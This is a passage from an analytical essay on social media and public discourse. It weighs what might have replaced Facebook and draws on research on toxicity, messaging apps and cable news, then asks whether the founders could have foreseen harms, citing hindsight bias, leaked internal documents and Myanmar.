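### Why a ban doesn't recreate a world without the platform

Most of these interruptions were short. X was unavailable in Brazil for 39 days and Parler was unavailable for about six weeks, which left little time for new alternatives to develop. Most users in Ventura and colleagues' study also returned to X afterwards.

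India's TikTok ban, which began in 2020 and was part of Meta's evidence at trial, avoids the problem of a quick return. But Facebook and Instagram were already available in India, and the court found that people turned to them. Even a ban lasting many years would begin in a country where a few large companies already had the audience, the advertisers and the software.

The rivals that users move to would have been different if the original platform had never existed. Gettr copied Twitter, so we can't learn much from it about what its users would have done without Twitter. Instagram and YouTube now offer streams of short videos much like TikTok's, which makes them easy substitutes today, but they might have developed differently without TikTok.

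As in the deactivation experiments, users keep their old opinions, so comparing a Brazilian's behaviour before and after the ban would miss any lasting harm from her years on Twitter. The comparison could also exaggerate what she lost, because a local forum that Twitter had driven out of business years earlier might have suited her better than X or Bluesky, and the ban couldn't bring it back.

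## Which forums might have existed instead

In "Counterfactuals about social media", an April 2019 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to suppose that nearly all the complaints about social media were correct and that Facebook, Twitter and the others then shut down. He predicted that new platforms would replace them and behave no better. The Foundation for Economic Education reprinted the post as *Social Media Is Not the Problem* (2019).

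### Cowen's argument and the case against it

Cowen thinks America is unlikely to censor the internet as China does, because of public opinion and the First Amendment. Without censorship, he expects substitutes for the current platforms to appear, possibly based abroad. They might carry fewer ads, earn less and be harder to use, but the technology to publish any idea to everyone already exists, and people would still find the bad ideas through search and sharing. He sees no economic reason to expect smaller, poorer companies to act more responsibly. The printing press and radio also changed which ideas were popular, so he would rather people tried to win the new arguments than went after the companies that provide the medium.

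Mueller (2019) supports him on different grounds, arguing in *Challenging the Social Media Moral Panic* that people have always done the good and bad things they now do on social media, and that the platforms have made this behavior visible. That may explain some of the alarm, but it can't explain why hate crime rose in nationalist Russian cities where more people happened to join VK.

Cowen's critics start from network effects, which make a network more valuable to each user as more people join. These effects can keep people on a network because others are there, even if they would all prefer to leave together, so Facebook's popularity doesn't show that its users would choose it again. The critics also think design matters a great deal, because a company that decides which posts people see has far more influence than a maker of blank tablets. But some of them accept that if Facebook closed,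 a clone would probably replace it. They expect most of the improvement to come from people who moved to email and blogs in the meantime, or from new rules that stopped the clones using the same methods.

Both sides expect imitators, but they disagree about whether anything else could have held a large audience and how much difference it would have made.

The Economist's *What would happen if Facebook were turned off?*, published two months before Cowen's post, leaves open whether a similar network would have become dominant anyway or the Facebook era depended on passing circumstances, such as a founding date just as huge numbers of people were coming online. The article compares this with research by Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch on Roman towns, where people could remain in a worse place for centuries because everybody else was there. More towns survived the fall of the empire in France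 than in Britain, so the French largely stayed where the Romans had put them, while the British later built new towns with better access to the sea.

Cowen asks about a shutdown in 2019, when billions of people were used to feeds and engineers knew how to build them. Judging what Facebook changed requires going back to about 2004, when blogs and forums already let people publish to the world but nobody had shown that a ranked feed of friends' posts could attract a billion users. His argument is therefore stronger on the effects of closing the platforms than on what would have happened if they had never existed.

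### A rival with a similar feed

Some large social network would almost certainly have existed without Facebook. Russia had two of its own. One of them, VK, began only two years after Facebook, but it was so similar to Facebook that it is weak evidence of independent invention.

Whether a rival would have ranked posts by engagement would have depended partly on how it made money. Meta's advertising revenue grew from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Any network funded by ads would have had the same reason as Meta to try whatever kept people scrolling.

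The main apps have also become very similar. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on posts from friends. Both had moved towards short videos by strangers, which Meta calls Reels. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

If one of these apps had taken another's place, public discourse would probably have been much the same. It could still have differed somewhat, because companies with the same business model can choose different ranking weights. According to X's former head of product, changing how much predicted replies counted was enough to remove most of the ragebait there.

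### A similar feed with weaker moderation

The alternative could also have been worse. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) compared about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. They counted a comment as toxic if Google's Perspective software scored it above 0.6 out of 1 for rudeness or disrespect.

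| Discussions | Years | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet, news | 1992–2005 | 9% |
| Facebook, news | 2009–2016 | 6% |
| YouTube, news | 2006–2022 | 7% |
| Reddit, news | 2018 | 9% |
| Twitter, news | 2020–2022 | 7% |
| Telegram, news | 2018–2022 | 2% |
| Gab, all topics | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Voat, news | 2013–2020 | 19% |

Gab and Voat, an imitation of Reddit, were the most toxic, and neither moderated much. But Avalle and colleagues describe Usenet, a system of discussion groups older than the web, as unmoderated too, and its news discussions were no more toxic than Reddit's. Gab and Voat were probably more toxic because they attracted people whom larger sites had banned or annoyed. A weakly moderated network with an ordinary audience might therefore have been much less toxic than Voat.

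A network with weak moderation was unlikely to become the dominant one, but not so unlikely that the comparison can leave it out. Most such networks have stayed small. Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, had a little over 3 million users by 2024, according to an interview with the media scholar Margaret Ng in MediaWell's *Social Media Stampedes* (2025), and people who could still use Twitter mostly preferred it to Gettr. But these platforms had to compete with larger ones that already had the audience, and a large network can relax its moderation and keep many of its users, as Twitter did. After Elon Musk bought it and loosened the rules, only 5.7% of the journalists Ng studied deleted their accounts or made them private.

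### Forums, blogs and subscriptions

People may not have been politer on the forums and blogs that came before feeds, though many who dislike feeds remember them fondly. Avalle and colleagues found that 8% of comments in Usenet's politics groups were toxic, slightly more than under Facebook's news posts. Longer conversations were more toxic on every platform they studied except Usenet politics. They conclude that human behaviour plays a pivotal role in online hostility, since the patterns persisted through three decades of changing platforms.

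The figures show that hostility occurred without ranked feeds. They are less informative about what ranking adds, because they count the comments people wrote, not how many people saw each one. If 8% of comments are toxic, ranking software could raise their share of what users read to 16% by promoting them, or lower it to 4% by burying them. The datasets also cover different years and subjects, and a modern classifier may misread slang from 1995.

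People also have to go looking for a forum, so in a world of forums they would probably have come across fewer political insults by accident, but also less news. People who left Facebook knew less about current events.

In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) studied nearly 500 million comments from Wikipedia and Reddit, where users' votes move posts up or down. Before 2013, users of both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. Wikipedia has no recommendation feed, so a feed on the site can't have caused the change there. Politics may have become angrier everywhere, or people may have brought habits from ranked platforms with them. Facebook's broad switch to ranking also dates from about 2013, which fits the second explanation, but smartphones were spreading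 in the same years and could also have contributed.

The most active users were the most toxic group on Reddit, while the least active were the most toxic on Wikipedia. Perhaps people who spend years writing an encyclopedia together have to learn to get along, or the rude ones leave early. Either way, heavy use of an online forum doesn't always come with hostility.

Bluesky is a newer test of a different design, in which users can choose among feeds that other people build. Newcomers needed an invitation until it opened to the public on 6 February 2024. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (Nogara, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) covers 56 days of activity around the opening. Daily users rose almost sixfold to a peak of a million, then quickly fell to slightly above the earlier level. Toxicity was low and did not change noticeably when the new users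 arrived. Only 0.08% of posts linked to news sites rated very poorly for reliability, and ten accounts posted 62% of those links.

These results are good for public discourse, but they may not all be due to Bluesky's design. The largest community consisted of Japanese users sharing explicit cartoons, who had little reason to link to news of any quality. The researchers could rate only about 16% of the posts with links. Among users who shared at least five links to sites with a political rating, about 75% leaned left and 7% leaned right. Quelle and Bovet's *Bluesky* (2024) likewise found almost no questionable news and hardly any users to the right of centre. If Bluesky had been America's main network, conservatives would have used it too, and nobody knows how polite the conversation would have stayed.

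Blogs and forums also do only some of what Facebook does. *On Social Spaces* (2017) is a blog post responding to a proposal that everyone leave Facebook for blogs and Twitter. It agrees that people should put their longer thoughts on blogs but argues that the switch would leave important needs unmet. A blog is a poor way to organize a party or hear that an old classmate has had a baby. Without Facebook, somebody would have built a service for these things, and people would have had strong reasons to pay attention to it.

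Subscriptions could have removed the need for advertising, but people don't seem eager to pay. Sunstein (2019), in *Valuing Facebook*, found that Americans would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to give it up. He suggests that some of them may have been protesting the idea of a charge. European regulators make Meta offer versions without ads, for €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 in the app, and fewer than one user in 10,000 has accepted. Because the free version is still available, this is better evidence of how little people will pay to avoid ads than of what they would pay if there were no free network.

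A charity could have funded a social network instead. In *On Social Media and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines users owning the record of who knows whom, so that a new service, perhaps a nonprofit like Wikipedia, wouldn't have to rebuild the network from nothing. This would reduce the first service's advantage, but for it to have worked in 2004, somebody would have had to build the shared record before a company built a private one.

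### Private messaging groups

Messaging groups were probably the forum most likely to grow regardless of what Facebook did. WhatsApp started independently in 2009, and Facebook didn't buy it until 2014. The share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that as smartphones spread, people came to prefer texting a group of close friends to posting for a thousand acquaintances.

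WhatsApp doesn't rank messages. It is the most used social platform in India, with more than 500 million users, according to Carney (2022) in *How does social media influence democracy?* During the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, Carney recruited over 3,000 users and offered randomly chosen ones a link to a group run by one of the two main parties. After about four weeks, people offered a link were better at telling true headlines from false ones and slightly fonder of the party whose group they had joined, but they showed no sign of disliking its opponents more.

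Carney also set up copies of the groups that relayed the party's messages but not those of ordinary members. These copies had weaker effects, so the conversation among members seems to have mattered. But the two parties grew out of the same movement, and groups run by more bitter rivals might have turned out worse.

Evidence from Brazil is less encouraging. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues studied more than 700 WhatsApp users and asked some of them to turn off automatic downloads of pictures, video and audio for three weeks before the 2022 presidential election. CSMaP's *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps* reports that this group remembered seeing fewer false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations, and somewhat fewer true stories. They were no less likely to believe the rumours, and no less polarized. Most false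 stories on WhatsApp spread as images and clips that people forward between chats, often without a visible source, which makes them hard to check.

In *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (2025), Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues ran similar experiments in Brazil, India and South Africa. For four weeks before an election, they paid people either to avoid images and video on WhatsApp or to limit their use of the app to ten minutes a day. Participants saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but they also kept up less well with political news. Their political attitudes did not change, and they felt better. These results are much like those of the experiments in which people were paid to leave Facebook, although WhatsApp has no ranked feed.

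Groups also vary widely in how toxic they are. In Avalle and colleagues' data, 2% of comments in Telegram's news chats were toxic, compared with 12% in its conspiracy chats. Alvisi, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *From toxicity to conformity*, examined more than 500 million Telegram messages and found that most users adjust to the chat they are in and are ruder when others are rude. If people had argued mainly in private groups, they might therefore have had many civil conversations and some very nasty ones, and outsiders would have been unable to see or answer either.

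### Television, radio and newspapers

Defenders of social media often point out that older media were already dividing Americans. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) provides some of the best evidence. People watch channels with low numbers more, and Fox News might be channel 25 in one town and channel 65 in another. Its number depended largely on when each cable company upgraded its equipment and signed its deals, and wasn't correlated with how an area had voted before Fox existed. Satellite viewers, who all had the same channel numbers, watched no more Fox in places where its local cable number was low.

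An extra two and a half minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched because of its channel number. Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which viewers choose channels close to their own politics and move towards what they watch, which makes them like those channels even more. In the model, cable news increased ideological polarization by about as much as surveys recorded over the decade, which was a fairly small amount. Removing Fox from cable in the model lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and 6.34 points in 2008. The 2008 figure is surprisingly large and depends on how the model represents opinions building up over the years.

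They also estimate that Fox would have attracted more viewers with a much more centrist slant. If that is right, the pursuit of an audience alone can't explain the channel's politics. Even without engagement ranking, media owners' political opinions could still have shaped coverage.

Older media have kept much of this influence. In *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) used records of what tens of thousands of Americans watched and browsed from 2016 to 2019. In an average month, about 17% of Americans got at least half of their television news from partisan channels on one side, while about 4% got at least half of their online news from partisan sites on one side. Television viewers with one-sided diets were also more likely than their online counterparts to have kept the same diet after six months, about ten times as likely on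 the left and about 4.5 times as likely on the right.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The 17% figure includes CNN as a left-wing channel, and without CNN it is about 12%. The online records cover only website visits on laptops and desktops, so they miss phone use and whatever people read inside a feed without clicking.

Switching news channels can also change people's minds. Picot reports in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN for 30 days in 2020. *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, the published study, found that the viewers learned from the change and their attitudes became more moderate. But showing Facebook users fewer posts from their own side that autumn had no measurable effect, perhaps because politics was a small part of their feeds.

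Once the public had the internet, it was unlikely to go back to television and newspapers alone. But television would have existed with or without feeds. A fair comparison is therefore between cable news plus Facebook and cable news plus forums or WhatsApp, and much of the partisan hostility people blame on feeds would be present in both cases.

### Whether ranking was inevitable

Removing one company would have changed little if several had invented ranked feeds separately, but it might have changed a lot if the others were all copying that company.

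The court's account of how Facebook and Instagram came to show mostly strangers' videos favours inevitability. It lists six causes:

- the spread of smartphones
- faster and cheaper mobile data
- better AI for choosing videos
- friend lists full of people whom users no longer cared about
- competition from TikTok
- a growing reluctance to post in public

No social media company created the first two, and several could have used the third. The court also treated the move to strangers' videos as a response to what consumers wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*. People did watch the videos, but the audits of Twitter are a reason not to assume that people want what they engage with.

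The history of the change looks more like copying. TikTok reached the United States in 2018, and the court found that Meta copied it when it added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. Ranking of friends' posts spread more slowly. Facebook made a broad switch to it in 2013, and Twitter, Instagram and VK did the same in 2016. Facebook had owned Instagram since 2012, so Instagram isn't a separate case, and Twitter and VK had had years to watch how Facebook's feed performed. That leaves very little evidence of independent invention. But Amazon and Netflix were recommending products and films by predicted taste before Facebook had a feed, so the basic idea was available to anyone with too many posts to show.

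Copying still limits how much one company can delay or hasten a change. If Twitter would have ranked its timeline in 2016 regardless, Facebook brought ranking forward by three years, or by six counting from 2010, when it was already scoring posts. The true figure could be larger, because Twitter might have waited without Facebook's example, or smaller, because another network might have faced the same flood of posts sooner. TikTok's feed of strangers' videos came two years before Reels. Since Meta was copying TikTok, the format might have taken longer than that to appear without it, although YouTube was already recommending strangers' videos, which suggests a shorter delay.

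The harm from bringing a change forward is the yearly difference multiplied by the number of years:

harm from acceleration = years brought forward × (yearly score without ranking − yearly score with it)

If discourse scores −3 a year without ranking and −10 with it, a company that introduces ranking three years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived lowers the total score by 21 points. After those three years, the company makes no difference unless the habits or partisan hatred formed in that time last.

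Reddit, the ad-free Wikipedia and the mostly chronological Mastodon show that other designs could survive, but replacing Facebook is harder. Wikipedia doesn't help people keep up with friends, and Reddit also ranks posts by popularity, using votes. Mastodon had a big chance to gain users when Musk took over Twitter, but in the first six months only about 21% of the journalists Ng followed there posted more on Mastodon than on Twitter.

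That disappointing result is better evidence about network effects than about chronological feeds, since those journalists' readers were still on Twitter. Ng gives another example. Threads, Meta's rival to X, became a popular place to discuss politics in Taiwan during the 2024 elections, but it didn't catch on in the same way in the United States, where X was too well established. Its success depended on which platforms were already established, as one would expect if the Facebook era owed something to luck.

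An early leader can also prevent a better successor. The 80,000 Hours careers advice page *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* notes that in a crowded field somebody else would probably have done the same thing soon afterwards, but that a new project can also stop someone from starting a better one. The FTC argued that Facebook bought WhatsApp because it feared WhatsApp would build its own social network. The judge ruled only that Meta has no monopoly now, so his decision doesn't settle whether an independent WhatsApp or Instagram would have developed differently.

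### Averaging over the possibilities

Since nobody knows which replacement would have won, one can give each a probability and take the average:

expected net effect = V(platform) − (p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + …)

V is again the value of public discourse, and each p is the chance that a given replacement would have existed. In the invented example below, the platform scores −10. Private groups and older media share a row to keep the table short.

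| Replacement | Score | Probability if ranking was likely | Probability if ranking was avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival with a similar feed | −10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Similar feed, weaker moderation | −14 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Forums, blogs and subscriptions | −3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Messaging groups or older media | −6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | | −8.6 | −5.8 |
| Platform's net effect | | −1.4 | −4.2 |

With the first set of probabilities, the platform makes discourse 1.4 points worse than its replacement would have. With the second, the harm is 4.2 points, three times as large, even though the platform is the same. Each 0.1 of probability moved from the similar rival to the forums adds 0.7 points of harm.

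The evidence fits the first set better for the years after smartphones became common, because by then the money, the technology and the example of earlier feeds all favoured ranking. It is much harder to say which set fits 2004. The scores are even more doubtful. Given Usenet's record, −3 seems generous for forums, at least on hostility, and the evidence on WhatsApp comes from people who mostly had other platforms too.

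The average also doesn't match any single alternative. With the first set, there is a 60% chance that the platform made no difference, a 10% chance that it was 4 points better than what would have existed instead, and a 30% chance that it was 4 or 7 points worse. The actual alternative would also have been a mixture, since people use several of these forums in a day.

Each score combines benefits and harms, so weighing them differently can reverse the result. Suppose the platform's −10 consists of −14 for hostility and +4 for participation, and the forums' −3 consists of −4 and +1. The forums are 7 points better. Someone who cares twice as much about participation would score the platform −6 and the forums −2, a gap of 4. Someone who cares four times as much would score the platform +2 and the forums 0, and would prefer the platform.

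A single score also doesn't show who is harmed. Ten points of harm could mean that millions of people are slightly more irritated by the other party, or that a few hundred refugees live in fear of arson. A replacement with the same total might spare the refugees but leave people in a country with state-run television without their only independent source of news. The people affected would have good reason to object to treating these harms as interchangeable.

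## What founders and companies could have foreseen

Someone can make public discourse worse without deserving blame for it. People who defend the founders of social media companies often say that nobody in 2004 could have known what a website for college students would do to politics. As an argument, this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they could reasonably have foreseen it.
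2. The founders could not reasonably have foreseen the harm to public discourse.
3. The founders are therefore not to blame for that harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most people accept something like the first one. For example, a host who serves peanuts to a guest with an allergy that nobody knew about has done nothing wrong. The second premise is harder to judge because it doesn't specify how precisely the founders had to foresee the harm, or by what date.

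### What counts as foreseeing a harm

In two cases in the early 1960s, British judges had to decide how precisely a defendant must have been able to foresee a harm to be liable for it. In one, Post Office workers had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody would have predicted an explosion, but the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because a child burning himself on a lamp was the kind of accident the workers should have guarded against. In the other case, a ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The Privy Council ruled that the ship's operators were not liable for the fire, because they could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn on water,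 and fire damage was a different kind of harm from fouling.

By this standard, it's enough if Facebook's founders could have foreseen in 2004 that their site might make people more hostile or worse informed, even though nobody there could have predicted Russian trolls. But a kind of harm can be too broad to be useful. Anybody could have predicted that some people would be nasty to each other on Facebook, as they are on the telephone. A sensible test is whether a founder who made the prediction would have known what to do differently.

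The date matters because a company decides to launch its feed and then decides to keep it, usually many times and with better information each time. Not knowing about a harm at launch doesn't excuse what the company does ten years later. Similarly, a drug company still has to act when doctors report a side effect it could not have known about when it began selling a pill.

A company also has more reason to look for harm as it grows:

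expected harm = probability of harm × harm per user × number of users

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a feed does $2 worth of damage per user, so the expected harm is 10 cents per user. (The dollar figures here are invented.) With a million users, about as many as Facebook had at the end of 2004, the total expected harm is $100,000, and few people would expect the founders to spend $3 million on researchers to investigate it. With two billion users, as in 2017, the total is $200 million, and $3 million for the same researchers is small by comparison. The duty to investigate would therefore have grown with the number of users, even if nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

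### Warnings from before the platforms

Psychologists knew in the 1980s that people can be ruder online. In *Social Psychological Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication* (1984), Sara Kiesler, Jane Siegel and Timothy McGuire had groups of three students reach decisions either face to face or by computer. The students on computers swore at and insulted each other more, and their groups moved further from the members' original positions.

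Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson applied economics to the same subject in *Electronic Communities* (1996). They started from the fact that people can keep up with only a limited number of contacts. Geography used to determine who those contacts were, so a villager with ten of them might share her politics with three. The internet would let her pick all ten from anywhere. If she preferred people like herself, she could end up with ten who agreed with her and lose touch with the neighbours who didn't. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson called this "cyberbalkanization". They did not think it was inevitable, because someone who wanted variety could use the same technology to find more of it than any village offers.

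The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the worry famous in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that democracy depends on people coming across views they have not chosen and sharing some experiences with fellow citizens. He feared that people would filter their news until each was reading a "Daily Me", a term he took from the technologist Nicholas Negroponte. He also cited experiments in which like-minded people became more extreme after talking to one another.

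These writers foresaw one kind of harm, the hardening of political camps, and a founder could have read all three. But they would have been of limited help to someone designing a feed. Van Alstyne, Brynjolfsson and Sunstein worried about users shutting out their opponents, so a founder persuaded by *Republic.com* might have concluded that the cure was a feed full of posts nobody had asked for. Yet the audit of X by Epstein and colleagues found that the ranked feed promoted posts that clashed with users' values, and showing Facebook users fewer posts from their own side did not make them less polarized.

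### Why the correct warnings look obvious now

We can find someone who predicted almost anything, so an early warning alone doesn't show that a sensible person should have listened. Hindsight bias makes that harder to judge, because an outcome seems more predictable once we know it happened.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. Readers who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Fischhoff told a second group that the British had won and asked how likely each ending had been, given the events in the account. They put a British victory at 57%. Another group was told that the Gurkhas had won, and rated a Gurkha victory at 38%, against 21% among those who didn't know the ending. In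 another experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still couldn't ignore it.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened.

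Anyone who now says that the harm of social media was obvious in 2004 is in the position of Fischhoff's second group. They have also probably forgotten the warnings that did not hold up. In 1998, for example, *Internet Paradox*, a study of Pittsburgh families by Robert Kraut and colleagues, linked internet use to loneliness and depression. In 2002, the researchers reported that when they went back to many of the same people, most of the bad effects had disappeared. A founder who looked up the research in 2004 would have found that one of the best-known warnings about the internet had largely not held up in a follow-up.

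The best protection against hindsight is to rely on what people wrote at the time, but whistle-blowers and lawyers already know how things turned out when they choose which documents to release. If a company's staff write a thousand forecasts a year, a few will turn out right by luck.

### The early years

The first large protest against Facebook's feed was about privacy. In September 2006, within days of the launch of News Feed, around 700,000 of the site's roughly ten million users joined a group demanding changes to it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's co-founder and chief executive, apologized and added privacy controls, but kept the feed. According to David Kirkpatrick's history of the company, *The Facebook Effect* (2010), users viewed 12 billion pages that August and 22 billion in October. Students had also returned from their holidays, and Facebook had opened to the general public, so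 the feed did not cause all of the increase.

This episode mostly supports the founders, since the protesters did not predict angrier politics and most of them soon used the feed happily enough. Facebook drew the convenient lesson that complaints pass and usage figures are reliable. It could also have learned that the feed spreads outrage, which its staff had watched happen in the product's first week. The protest group grew so quickly partly because News Feed showed people whenever a friend joined it.

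The 2011 uprisings in Arab countries are better evidence that reasonable people expected social media to do good. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who ran a Facebook page that helped start the Egyptian protests, told CNN on the day President Mubarak fell that giving people the internet was enough to liberate a society. Few people had better grounds for an opinion, and he had no stake in Facebook. He later said he had been wrong. VK was later found to have helped Russians organize protests, which suggests that the optimists were right about mobilization, if not about what would follow.

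There were sceptics too. Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion*, published that January, warned that dictators would use the internet for surveillance and propaganda. Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble*, published in May, warned about ranking software in particular. Pariser, a left-wing activist, had noticed that posts by his conservative friends were vanishing from his Facebook page, apparently because he clicked on them less. But the danger he described was again that people would see too little of the other side.

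Zuckerberg publicly played down Facebook's role in the uprisings, saying it would be arrogant for a technology company to claim much of one. But in a February 2012 letter to investors, he predicted that people who could share their views would make governments more responsive. That prediction makes it hard to argue that his product's political effects were unforeseeable, though it doesn't prove he foresaw any harm. If he thought Facebook could improve governments, he had reason to ask whether it could also make politics worse.

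### The growth years

In June 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president who had helped build News Feed, sent colleagues a memo called "The Ugly", which BuzzFeed News published in 2018 (Mac, Warzel and Kantrowitz, *Growth At Any Cost*). He wrote that connecting people might lead to someone's death by exposing them to bullies, or that terrorists might use Facebook's tools to coordinate an attack. He added that the company connected people anyway because it believed that anything that connected more people more often was good.

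When the memo came out, Bosworth said that he disagreed with it, had disagreed with it even when he wrote it, and had wanted to provoke a debate about growth. Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it, and that the company had never believed the ends justify the means. Both replies are believable, but they concern what Facebook's leaders valued rather than what they could foresee. Bosworth could hardly have provoked a debate about a risk his colleagues couldn't imagine. The memo is still weak evidence about public discourse, because the harms it discusses, bullying and terrorism, are things users do to each other, and it doesn't mention ranking.

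Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, went further in an interview with Axios in November 2017. He said that the founders had set out to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible, that likes and comments exploited a weakness in human psychology, and that he, Zuckerberg and others had understood this and done it anyway. He also said that he had not really understood the consequences of a network growing to a billion people or more. Parker had left the presidency in 2005, before News Feed existed, and was recalling his thoughts from twelve years earlier, something that people in Fischhoff and Beyth's study did badly. His remarks, which critics quote as a confession, support the claim that the founders meant to hold people's attention, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone expected this to damage politics.

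An internal Facebook presentation from 2016 about political groups in Germany is more telling. Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal described it in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020). A Facebook researcher had found extremist content in more than a third of the large groups. When people joined extremist groups, 64% of the time it was because Facebook's own software had recommended them. Unlike readers of *Republic.com*, anybody reading the presentation would know what to change. Facebook replied that the article left out much of what it had done since, including limits on which groups it recommends. That is a fair answer about later years, but in giving it Facebook also conceded that it could work on the problem.

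### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", mostly among friends and family. Zuckerberg said the change would be good for people's well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site as a result.

The details came out in September 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal and the authorities. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) that an early version of the formula gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Leaving out the adjustments, these weights would give the following scores to the two posts in the earlier invented example about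 a school budget, with likes counted first and replies second:

- Calm post: (1 × 0.10) + (30 × 0.005) = 0.25
- Hostile post: (1 × 0.04) + (30 × 0.03) = 0.94

The hostile post scores almost four times as high, although nobody at Facebook need have wanted that.

Within about a year of the change, Facebook's data scientists wrote that it was having unhealthy side effects on political and news content. In 2019, colleagues in Europe passed on complaints from political parties, including one in Poland whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Politicians have an incentive to blame someone else for their attack ads, so one shouldn't rely too heavily on that figure. But the complaint was specific, it came from people who watched their own numbers closely, and the company had it in writing.

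The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017, Facebook's feed ranking counted an "angry" reaction five times as much as a like. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Facebook cut the weight in stages, to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

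A Facebook spokesperson said that no ranking change could be the source of divisions that had been growing for decades. An engineering executive said that people find ways to exploit any ranking formula, and that the company employs teams to deal with them. Zuckerberg wrote that it made no sense to accuse Facebook of pushing angry posts for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear next to them. The company also objected that Haugen had selected a tiny fraction of millions of documents.

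These replies reasonably answer the charge that Facebook set out to make people angry, but they are weaker against the charge that it found out what the formula was doing and was slow to fix it. Facebook did reduce the effect for political and health posts in 2020, and announced more changes for political posts in August 2021. The documents record what employees believed, and they could have been wrong about the effect on users. In the Meta experiments during the 2020 election, a chronological feed did not detectably reduce polarization. The employees' warnings could still have been good enough to require action, even if they overstated the harm.

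### Warnings from Myanmar

The clearest case of a company being warned of a harm comes from Myanmar, where Facebook was the whole internet for many people. In *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported that outsiders had warned the company for years about attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Aela Callan, a documentary maker, met a Facebook vice-president in November 2013 to discuss hate speech against Muslims. In July 2014, a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and led to riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In 2015, David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

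At the start of that year, Facebook had two post reviewers who could read Burmese. In August 2017, the army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people seeking to spread hate, and called the company's response slow and ineffective.

Facebook largely accepted this. It commissioned an outside assessment, and one of its managers, Alex Warofka, wrote in November 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. By then it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers and had removed the army's commander-in-chief from the platform. According to the assessment, Facebook alone could not fix the country's problems.

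Nobody knows how many people would have died without Facebook. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades and had other ways to spread propaganda. Most of the early warnings also concerned posts that Facebook failed to remove, so a chronological feed with two Burmese reviewers might have been nearly as dangerous. But the case is strong evidence that the company could have foreseen the violence. The warnings specified the country, the victims and the kind of violence, and Facebook received them years before the worst of it. They also made it obvious that the company should hire people who could read the posts.

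### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a new technology is usually easy to change while its effects are hard to predict, and that by the time they are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

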